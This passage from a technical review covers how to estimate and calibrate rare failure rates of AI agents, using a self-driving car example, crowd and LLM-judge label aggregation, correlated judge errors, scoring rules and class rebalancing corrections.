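Here α is the rater's ability on class k, and β is the difficulty the case would have if it belonged to class k. The model pulls both towards their averages for the class, which keeps the estimates stable when a rater has seen few examples. As before, expectation–maximisation fits the model to the raters' labels alone.

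Singer and colleagues report tests on 33 crowdsourced datasets, and their averages cover 16 with two classes and 11 with more. The table shows the two-class results. Minority recall is the share of the rarer class that the combined labels recover, and balanced accuracy is the average recall across the two classes. PLAT is an older method designed for imbalanced labels.

| Method | Minority recall, all | Balanced accuracy, all | Minority recall, at least 3 to 1 | Balanced accuracy, at least 3 to 1 |
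|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.732 | 0.809 | 0.732 | 0.787 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.811 | 0.844 | 0.803 | 0.814 |
| PLAT | 0.859 | 0.821 | 0.881 | 0.781 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.888 | 0.802 |

CC-Rasch finds about 5 percentage points more of the rare class than Dawid–Skene overall, and 8 or 9 points more on the more imbalanced datasets. On the datasets with more than two classes, its recall was 0.722, compared with 0.691 for Dawid–Skene.

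CC-Rasch also raises more false alarms than Dawid–Skene, and its balanced accuracy is lower on the imbalanced two-class datasets. On a product-matching dataset where the rare class makes up about 12% of cases, CC-Rasch raised minority recall from 0.640 to 0.825, but its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) fell from 0.843 to 0.707. These scores imply that about 60% of its flags were false, compared with under 20% for Dawid–Skene. That may be acceptable for a railway company looking for defects if a person checks every flag, but not for a failure model that treats the labels as true and has to give accurate probabilities.

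The evidence also comes from data in which the rare class is far more common than a good agent's failures. The rare class was 5% of cases in the most imbalanced dataset, while the car in the running example fails in 0.2% of its actions. In that dataset, CC-Rasch found no more of the rare class than majority vote did.

### What people miss when failures are rare

Rater quality also depends on how common failures are. People searching for something rare answer "no" more readily, so they miss more of it and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs in both airport baggage screening and radiology.

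Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, use data from an earlier experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and healthy ones. When 10% of the pictures showed blast cells, the average student missed 51.1% of the blast cells. Majority votes among three, five or seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies whatever most raters do. Singer and colleagues' condition rules out this failure of sensitivity.

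Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the effect in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. The researchers set the share of blast cells in these feedback images to either 20% or 50%. The other images, which needed labels, were the same in both conditions, and 20% of them showed blast cells. With the share at 20%, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

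Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. With the 20% stream, a crowd of nine that answered yes or no missed 28% of the blast cells, and averages of stated probabilities missed far fewer. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities with the formula

log-odds(new) = α × log-odds(old) + β,

fitting α and β on the images with known answers. Adjusting each person separately made matters worse, raising individual misses to 58%. The averages of these adjusted answers were much too low: about three-quarters of the images with averages between 2/7 and 3/7 did show blast cells. A further adjustment, this time of the averages, cut misses to about 9% with about 3% false alarms. One likely reason is that nine people who each lean slightly towards "blast" provide stronger evidence together than any of them does alone, and a plain average ignores this.

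A company that reviews its agent's actions could apply the same idea by mixing known failures into the review queue and telling reviewers when they miss one. False alarms would be a bigger problem for the company than for the blood-cell project. At a prevalence of 0.2%, each percentage point increase in the false-alarm rate adds about 100 false flags per 10,000 actions, compared with 20 real failures. The experiment also undermines the common shortcut of measuring reviewers' sensitivity on a balanced test set and assuming it holds in daily work. Reviewers who catch 90% of failures in a test where half the cases are failures may catch far fewer when failures are rare.

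### Raters who make the same mistakes

In Singer and colleagues' tests on one spam dataset with about 23 labels per item, all six aggregation methods recovered the same 9.7% of the rarer class. When most raters make the same mistake, the labels contain little information that any method could use to recover the truth.

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when failures are rare, because a small group of successes that look like failures can outnumber the real failures. If 0.5% of the successes in the three-rater example look this way and all three raters flag them, each rater's specificity only drops from 95% to 94.5%. But about 50 more successes receive three flags, alongside 34 failures, so the probability of failure after three flags drops from 97% to 40%.

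Dawid–Skene would not detect this problem, because it treats the raters' agreement on the look-alikes as evidence of accuracy. With these counts, it estimates a prevalence of 1.3% and a sensitivity of 0.85, and it gives a case with three flags a 98.5% probability of failure. That probability rises slightly when it should fall sharply.

LLM judges often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer to each. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

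Kaur's correction for clusters of similar prompts also gives a panel's effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product data, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so a new model added more information than a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel still beat each of its members, but Kohli's panel did not beat its best judge on any dataset.

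Stronger models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers, one of which was better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error correlation was 0.56, compared with about 0.20 among five weaker open-weight models. Adding those five to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three-model panel had the higher majority-vote accuracy, 93.3% against 91.5%, so maximising the effective number of votes, which measures redundancy, doesn't necessarily maximise accuracy.

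Asking the judges again under changed conditions can expose some of their shared errors without true labels. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) reorder the answers or make the instructions stricter, then see how the verdicts change. They combine these changes with signs of uncertainty and disagreement into a risk score for each verdict. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the panel's majority was wrong in 23% of all cases, but in only 6% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots, keeping only the lower-risk half reduced the error rate from 34% to 20%. People could then review the riskier half, though this would still miss mistakes that the judges repeat under every change to the prompt.

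### What a few true labels add

True labels from a careful human can directly reveal errors that judges share, but they do little to improve the panel's verdicts. Kohli gave Dawid–Skene and a weighted vote access to the correct answers, yet they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels to choose among several voting rules, including two designed to discount correlated judges. The procedure chose plain majority vote on each of eight datasets of factual claims.

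The labels are more useful when the goal is to estimate a probability. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, compared aggregation methods on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, with 38 judges. Dawid–Skene was right on 70.9% of the pairs and majority vote on 70.4%. But Dawid–Skene had a log loss of 1.68, against 0.57 for using the share of votes as the probability. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily, and answering "50%" to everything would score 0.69. Dawid–Skene's probabilities were far too confident because it treated the judges' overlapping opinions as independent evidence.

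Li also reports that adjusting the probabilities using as few as 30 labelled pairs cuts the log loss almost to zero, and that with about 100 pairs accuracy rises above 99%. These results are suspiciously good, because the adjustment hardly changed the order in which the scores ranked the pairs, and rescaling alone can't turn a ranking that is wrong on a quarter of the pairs into a nearly perfect one. If the correct answer carried the same label in every pair, a calibrator could get these results by learning that label and ignoring the votes.

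Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) report a more modest gain in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate a language model's overall failure rate from a small set of outputs labelled by both humans and a judge, and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They fit the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and restrict the last two to ranges that the human labels make plausible, so that a small sample can't produce absurd values. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

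Even these gains depend on the labeled cases including some failures. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample of 100 cases has an 82% chance of containing none. Labels from such a sample can help estimate the judges' specificity but not their sensitivity.

### What a handful of failures cannot settle

Dawid–Skene estimates are less reliable when there are few failures, even if the raters are independent. If a rater catches 14 of 20 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity runs from about 48% to 85%. Dawid–Skene has to estimate the same sensitivity without knowing which 20 cases are failures.

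The number of raters also limits what the labels can determine. The model's unknowns are the prevalence of failures and two error rates for each rater. With two raters, there are five unknowns but the frequencies of the flag and pass patterns supply only three independent numbers, so many combinations of prevalence and accuracy fit the labels equally well. With three raters, the eight possible patterns supply seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough to estimate them but not to check whether the raters' errors are independent.

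Rating scales make the shortage worse. With five possible scores, each Dawid–Skene matrix has 25 entries, and Ahn (2026) notes in *AGORA* that a few hundred items leave only a few observations per entry. Ahn's model uses the order of the scores to replace the matrix with one reliability and a few thresholds per judge. According to Ahn's analysis, Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. This saving doesn't extend to labels that are only "failure" or "fine", because each judge then has just two parameters, and one of them is estimated entirely from the rare failures.

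Finally, Dawid–Skene can swap failures and successes, because the model fits the votes exactly as well with the two labels exchanged. In the running calculation, a prevalence of 1% with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95 fits as well as a prevalence of 99% with a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.3. Starting from the majority vote usually leads to the right version. Engineers can also require that raters flag a larger share of failures than of successes, which means that sensitivity plus specificity exceeds 1. Checking the result against a few known failures is more direct.

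### From a judged rate to a true rate

Sometimes the question is only how often an agent fails, and a single judge has labelled a large number of cases. Let θ be the true failure rate and p the share of cases that the judge flags. The flags consist of the failures that the judge catches and the successes that it flags by mistake:

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

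p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper about screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and a way to allocate human labels that shortens the interval.

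If an agent fails once in 10,000 cases, a million cases contain 100 failures. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999 flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 successes, so about 92% of its flags are false. The judged failure rate is 0.109%, almost eleven times the true rate.

The correction recovers the true rate if the error rates are exact, but here even a small error in them can make the estimate badly wrong. If the true specificity is 99.90% but the engineers believe it is 99.91%, their estimate of the failure rate doubles. If they believe it is 99.89%, the estimate turns negative. Measuring the specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 human-labeled successes. This sensitivity to the judge's error rates is a central difficulty in estimating rare failure rates of language models.

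Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied the resulting correction to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would be much larger than a failure rate below 1%. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for pairs of human reviews, which the calibration set did not include.

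The correction also breaks down when sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1, because the denominator approaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can then widen sharply. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case involving an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. A check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the denominator is zero and no formula can recover the true rate from the check's output.

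In this case the LLM judge had noticed many of the problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of those, 114 described errors in the shopping cart or order confirmation, but the judge's scoring form had no category for such errors, and 113 ended up under "brand voice". The check that could block a release ignored these scores and responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. Engineers should therefore make sure a judge's findings reach the label before correcting for its errors.

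Correcting the labels for a failure model is even harder, because the formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in every situation. Suppose its specificity is 99.9% in most situations but 99% in long conversations. It will flag about 1% of long conversations even if the agent never fails in them, and a failure model trained on its labels will wrongly predict that the agent fails more often there. Engineers can prevent this by estimating the judge's error rates separately for each kind of situation, as Shen and colleagues do for different levels of confidence, but each kind then needs its own human labels.

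## Measuring calibration when almost nothing fails

Once engineers have labels they trust, they can check a failure model's probabilities against what happened. The usual scores average over every case, so the successes dominate them. In the running example, where 20 of 10,000 actions failed, a model that predicts a 0.2% failure rate everywhere can score almost as well as one that predicts each region's true failure rate.

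### The common scores

To draw a reliability diagram, engineers sort cases into bins by predicted probability and plot each bin's average prediction against the share of its cases that failed. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed rate in bin b − average prediction in bin b|,

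where n_b of the n cases fall into bin b. Researchers usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width.

Two other scores need no bins. For a prediction p and an outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −ln(p) for failures and −ln(1 − p) for successes.

Lower is better for both. Log loss is infinite if the model gives a 0% chance of failure to even one action that then fails. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that one wrong label can therefore distort the whole score.

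Medical statisticians also fit a straight line to the outcomes by logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = a + b × log-odds of the prediction.

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The calibration intercept is the value of a with b fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative intercept means the model overestimates risk.

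### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true probability always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well. Suppose an action will fail with probability q and the model predicts p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Log loss is strictly proper too. The average absolute error is not, because its expected value is

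q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q),

which is lowest at p = 0 whenever q is below one half. In the running example, always predicting 0% gives an absolute error of 0.0020, while the true regional rates give 0.0038.

A strictly proper rule also gives a better expected score to a model that has extra information and uses it optimally, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes. A model that predicts the true failure rate of each region must therefore score better on average than a constant prediction, but the difference may be tiny. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that an error of ε in a probability adds only ε² to the expected Brier score, so predicting 0% when the true probability is 0.1% adds one millionth.

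### The running example, scored

The table compares five failure models for the car. It gives the ECE for ten equal-width bins.

| Prediction beside white vehicles / elsewhere | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.002000 | infinite |
| 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.001996 | 0.0144 |
| 10% / 0.101% (true rates) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.001899 | 0.0111 |
| 0.1% / 0.201% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.001998 | 0.0151 |
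| 50% / 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.003515 | 0.0172 |

Always predicting 0% has an ECE of 0.002. Always predicting 0.2% lowers it to zero, so calibration error may fall only because a model has learned its base rate. The fourth model ranks the two regions backwards and underestimates the worse one by a factor of 100, yet its ECE is also zero. Both its predictions fall into the lowest bin, where the underestimate and the overestimate cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives a similar example, in which half the predictions in a bin are 35%, half are 65%, and the true rate is 50% throughout.

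Predicting the true rates lowers the Brier score by only 5% compared with always predicting 0.2%. No model that distinguishes only these two regions could do better, so the small improvement doesn't mean the model is poor. Hoessly lists that inference among the common misreadings of the Brier score, because even perfect predictions can score close to a constant prediction if most of the true risks are close to the average.

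Sampling noise can easily hide a gain this small. In a test of 10,000 actions, the gain in Brier score is about 0.0001 and its standard error about 0.00006, so a 95% interval would include zero. The same information lowers the log loss by 23%, or 2.6 standard errors, because log loss responds more strongly to the ten failures that the constant model gave a probability of only 0.2%. Comparing Brier scores from different test sets is even less reliable. The number of failures in 10,000 actions typically varies by four or five between tests, which changes the score by more than 20%.

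Despite its good ranking, the last model in the table has a worse Brier score than always predicting 0%. Its intercept is about −1.9, so its predicted odds of failure are about seven times too high overall, and its slope is 0.89. Training on rebalanced data can produce this kind of error. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found that such training raised the Brier scores of clinical models by 0.029 to 0.080. Neither constant model has a slope, because fitting a line requires at least two different predictions.

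### Scoring failures separately

One remedy is to calculate the Brier score separately for failures and successes, so that the successes don't dominate it. On the 20 failures, replacing the constant 0.2% with the true regional rates lowers the score from 0.996 to 0.904. The improvement is now 9%, and the standard error of the lower score is only about 0.02.

But the score on failures alone is not proper. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) warns that a model can bring it to zero by predicting 100% for everything. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (2021) suggests adding the scores for failures and successes, which prevents this but still favours exaggerated predictions. The sum is 0.90 for the true rates and 0.62 for the model that predicts 50% and 0.5%. It is lowest when a model predicts about 98% beside white vehicles and 34% elsewhere, because it gives the 20 failures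 as much weight as the 9,980 successes.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasts only after a disaster. In the paper's simulation, a forecaster who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast had an average error of 2.51, against 0.64 for the ideal forecaster. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecasts had the smaller error, 1.16 against 1.35.

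Low predictions for actions that failed are also weak evidence of poor calibration. The true regional rates average only 5% across the 20 failures, because half of those failures occurred where failure was very unlikely, so even a well-calibrated agent would give low predictions for them. Predictions for rare failures can also be too low. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) cites work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that models trained on imbalanced data underestimate the probability of the rare class even when overall calibration looks good.

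Engineers can safely weight actions by anything they know before the outcome. If every action beside a large white vehicle counts ten times, whether or not it fails, the true probability of failure is still the best prediction for each action. Engineers can also safely group actions by predicted probability, because the prediction is made before the outcome.

### Bins and regions with enough failures

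Bins of equal width put nearly all of a good agent's actions into the lowest bin. Bins with equal numbers of cases spread them out, but ten bins of 1,000 actions each would average only two failures per bin. Bins with equal numbers of failures are better. According to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024), most of the literature on reliability diagrams favours bins with roughly equal error bars. The relative standard error of a rare failure rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures, so bins with equal numbers of failures have equal relative error bars.

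Twenty failures fill four bins of five, and each bin's observed failure rate has a relative standard error of about 45%. If engineers close each bin at its fifth failure, the observed rate will also be about 25% too high on average, because the boundary always falls just after a failure. They can avoid this bias by choosing the boundaries on separate data.

Grouping cases by predicted failure rate can still hide errors that cancel out, so engineers should also check calibration within regions. Even without knowing the true rates, they could clearly reject a prediction of 0.2% beside white vehicles, where the 95% interval is 5% to 18%. Elsewhere the interval is 0.05% to 0.19%, which only just excludes 0.2%. Twenty failures can therefore be enough to reject the constant model, though too few to show that its Brier score is worse.

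This works because the engineers chose the regions in advance. Lane describes a "grouping diagram" that splits each bin into the two groups whose observed rates differ most. With only a handful of failures, searching for the most different groups will nearly always turn up a difference, so the engineers would have to confirm it on new data.

A logarithmic scale makes the size of a regional error easier to see. The constant estimate of 0.2% is a fiftieth of the true failure rate beside white vehicles and double the true rate elsewhere, so the errors are 1.7 and 0.3 in powers of ten. This error is undefined for a region with no observed failures, because zero has no logarithm. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases, doesn't work there either, because every resample contains no failures and the interval has zero width. The rule of three still gives an upper limit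 on the region's failure rate.

### How many failures each check needs

These are approximate requirements for the running example, assuming that reviewers label randomly chosen actions:

| Check | Failures | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on failures alone, standard error 0.02 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Gain in log loss from knowing the regions, 80% chance of detecting it | 23 | 12,000 |
| Gain in Brier score from knowing the regions, 80% chance of detecting it | 60 | 30,000 |
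| Total number of failures predicted, to within 20% | 100 | 50,000 |
| Five bins, standard error 22% in each | 100 | 50,000 |
| Calibration slope, 95% interval 0.2 wide | 400 | 200,000 |
| Failure rate beside white vehicles, standard error about 22% | 20 there | 20,000 |
| Failure rate in an average region of the same size, standard error 22% | 20 there | 1,000,000 |

A standard error of 22% is about 0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the requirements for bins and regions also apply to logarithmic errors.

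The figure for the slope comes from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, which recommends at least 400 events for an interval that narrow when 5% of patients have the outcome and their predicted risks vary widely. With about 50 events, the interval was wider than 0.5 on average, too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.8 from one of 1.2. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* reports that fewer events suffice for the slope when the outcome is rarer or the model discriminates better. The lowest prevalence it studied was also 5%, so 400 is only a rough guide for a car that fails in 0.2% of its actions.

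Few teams have the resources to check the whole range of predictions this closely. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* advises making the calibration curve precise at least near the probabilities where decisions change. For an agent that asks for help when it predicts a chance of failure above 1%, reviewers could concentrate on actions with predictions around 1%. Distinguishing a 20% chance from a 40% chance matters less, because the agent would ask for help in either case.

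### A loss for very small probabilities

Some failures are too rare to check by counting them in ordinary tests. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compare methods for estimating the probability that a small language model's top choice for the next token is a particular token. These probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They use reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so they can compare each estimate p with a nearly known probability q instead of with single outcomes.

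Squared error is a poor measure when failures are rare. If the true failure probability q is one in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰, while a tenfold overestimate has 81 times that. Errors on the rarest events also barely affect the average, since the same relative error produces a squared error 100 million times smaller when q is one in a billion.

Losses based on logarithms or ratios treat relative errors alike at every scale. The squared difference between ln p and ln q is one example. Another is the Itakura–Saito loss,

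q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

Both measures are infinite when the estimate p is zero, which is common when a search finds no example of the event. Wu and Hilton avoided this by rescaling the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power Bregman loss:

B(q | p) = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The loss integrates a penalty from the true probability q to the estimate p. At each point, the penalty is the distance from q multiplied by a weight. The weight is largest near zero, and a higher α makes it rise more steeply there, so underestimates are penalized more. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero. For any fixed q, the loss is still lowest only at p = q.

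To average over many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α − 2) so that a given relative error counts about equally at every scale. They can also multiply by q^(−γ) to give rarer events more weight. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much.

The effect of α is clearest for a tenfold error in each direction, leaving out the small correction from ε:

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
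|---|---|---|
| 0 (half the squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

Squared error penalizes the overestimate 100 times as much as the underestimate, and α = 3 does the reverse. α = 1.5 penalizes them equally. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risks, where false alarms matter less than missed dangers.

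The choice reversed the ranking of the two best estimators. One of them, QLD, tends to overestimate. The other, GA-AMLS, is less biased but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. These are their average losses on language models of three sizes:

| Layers | α = 1.5: GA-AMLS | α = 1.5: QLD | α = 2: GA-AMLS | α = 2: QLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
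| 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

Such reversals are not a defect of the loss, because different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Testers should therefore choose α before they see any results, based on how serious each kind of error is. Otherwise they could pick whichever value favours their own method.

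The scores also depend on ε. With the value Parulekar and Liu used at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 30 when the true probability is one in a billion and about 3,400 when it is one in 100,000. A larger ε would lower both penalties and improve the scores of methods that often return zero. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD was stable over almost the whole range of ε they tried.

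The reference values are noisy for the rarest events. A probability of one in a billion produces about four hits in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out events with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size with α = 1.5. The same limit applies much sooner to a failure model for a car. Engineers could use this loss to compare the model's predictions with each region's observed failure rate, but a region would need about 20 labelled failures for that rate to be as precise as the least precise reference values Parulekar and Liu kept.

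## Rebalancing the training data and repairing the probabilities

When a failure model is trained on 20 failures and 9,980 successes, the successes dominate its training loss, so predicting the failures correctly reduces that loss very little. Many engineers therefore rebalance the training data, usually until half the cases are failures. The model then predicts failure far more often than it happens. Engineers can often correct this, but the repair depends on how they rebalanced the data and how many failures they have.

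### Four ways to rebalance

Undersampling keeps all the failures and a random sample of the successes. For the car in the running example, this would give a balanced training set of 20 failures and 20 successes. Oversampling keeps every case and repeats each failure until it appears 499 times.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, adds invented failures instead of copies. It takes a failure xᵢ, picks another failure xⱼ from among its nearest neighbours (usually the closest five), and places a new point at random on the line between them:

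x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

If the car failed beside one ambulance at 30 km/h and beside another at 50 km/h, SMOTE might add a synthetic failure at 42 km/h. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues count more than 34,000 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing the method (*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, 2026).

Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each failure by a number w. If an action fails with probability q and the model predicts p, the expected log loss becomes

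−w q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q),

so the weight multiplies the predicted odds of failure by w. Repeating every failure w times changes the loss in the same way, and keeping only one success in w has the same effect on average. With w = 499, a model that fits the balanced data perfectly predicts a 98% chance of failure beside large white vehicles and 34% elsewhere. The true rates are 10% and 0.1%.

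### Converting the odds back

Bayes' rule shows how to undo the change. Let π be the true prevalence of failure and π′ the share of failures in the training set. For an action with features x,

true odds = π / (1 − π) × P(x | failure) / P(x | success)

training odds = π′ / (1 − π′) × P(x | failure) / P(x | success).

The last ratio is the same in both lines if the engineers added or removed cases at random within each class. Dividing one line by the other gives

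true odds = training odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π′ / (1 − π′)].

With a balanced training set and a true prevalence of 0.2%, this means dividing the odds by 499:

| Score from balanced data | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 33.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 83% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 98.2% | 10% |

The correction subtracts 6.2 from the log-odds of every prediction, so it leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In its simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the correction generally improved their calibration.

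The formula also predicts the size of the miscalibration. A model trained on balanced data should have a calibration intercept of about −4.6 if the true prevalence is 1%, −2.2 if it is 10% and −0.8 if it is 30%. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested logistic regression in simulations at these three prevalences. After undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, the median intercepts were at or below −4.5, −2.1 and −0.7, respectively.

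### Where the formula fails

The prediction holds less well for flexible models. The table compares it with the intercepts that Andersen and colleagues measured for four of their clinical models. All four had intercepts within 0.2 of zero when trained on the original data. Gradient boosting, which XGBoost also uses, builds decision trees one after another, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it.

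| Task and model | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

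The formula is close for all four undersampled models, although it missed by more than a point for an XGBoost model of weekly hypoglycaemia. Applying the formula to the intensive-care model trained with SMOTE would turn a mild overestimate into a severe underestimate, with odds about fourteen times too low.

SMOTE changes what failures look like as well as how many there are. It places synthetic failures between existing ones, so they are less spread out. If it paired failures at random, the synthetic ones would have two-thirds of the original variance, but it pairs near neighbours, which reduces the loss. It can also create impossible cases, such as a vehicle coded as 40% ambulance.

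Repeating failures causes a different problem because a flexible model can fit 499 copies of one failure by predicting a high risk at that exact point and hardly changing its predictions nearby. New failures rarely fall on the same point, so the model overestimates risk overall by less than the formula implies, but its remaining predictions are too extreme.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. It did not improve their average expected calibration error, which went from 0.090 to 0.096. On an income dataset, the error rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing the shape of the rare class's distribution.

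Even with undersampling, the formula can fail when there are few cases. In the running example, only 90 of the 9,980 successes happened beside large white vehicles. If engineers keep 20 successes at random, there is an 83% chance that none of those 90 is among them. Every training case beside a large white vehicle would then be a failure, and a flexible model could predict a 100% chance of failure there. The formula can't correct that prediction, because the odds are infinite and remain so when divided by 499.

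The right prevalence to use in the formula also depends on where the agent will work. In the city with more large white vehicles, the car's overall failure rate is 0.6%, but its rates are still 10% beside those vehicles and 0.1% elsewhere. Correcting with the old prevalence of 0.2% gives these rates, while the new prevalence would give 25% and 0.3%. The new prevalence is right only if failures become more or less common without changing what they look like, for example if a software update halves the odds of failure in every situation.

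### Recalibrating on held-out cases

When the formula doesn't apply, engineers can recalibrate the model, which means adjusting its probabilities on held-out cases with the natural share of failures. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits the same kind of line that Epping and colleagues fitted to people's stated probabilities:

log-odds(new) = a + b × log-odds(old).

The prevalence correction is the special case with b = 1 and a = −6.2. Fitting a corrects the calibration intercept, and fitting b as well corrects the slope.

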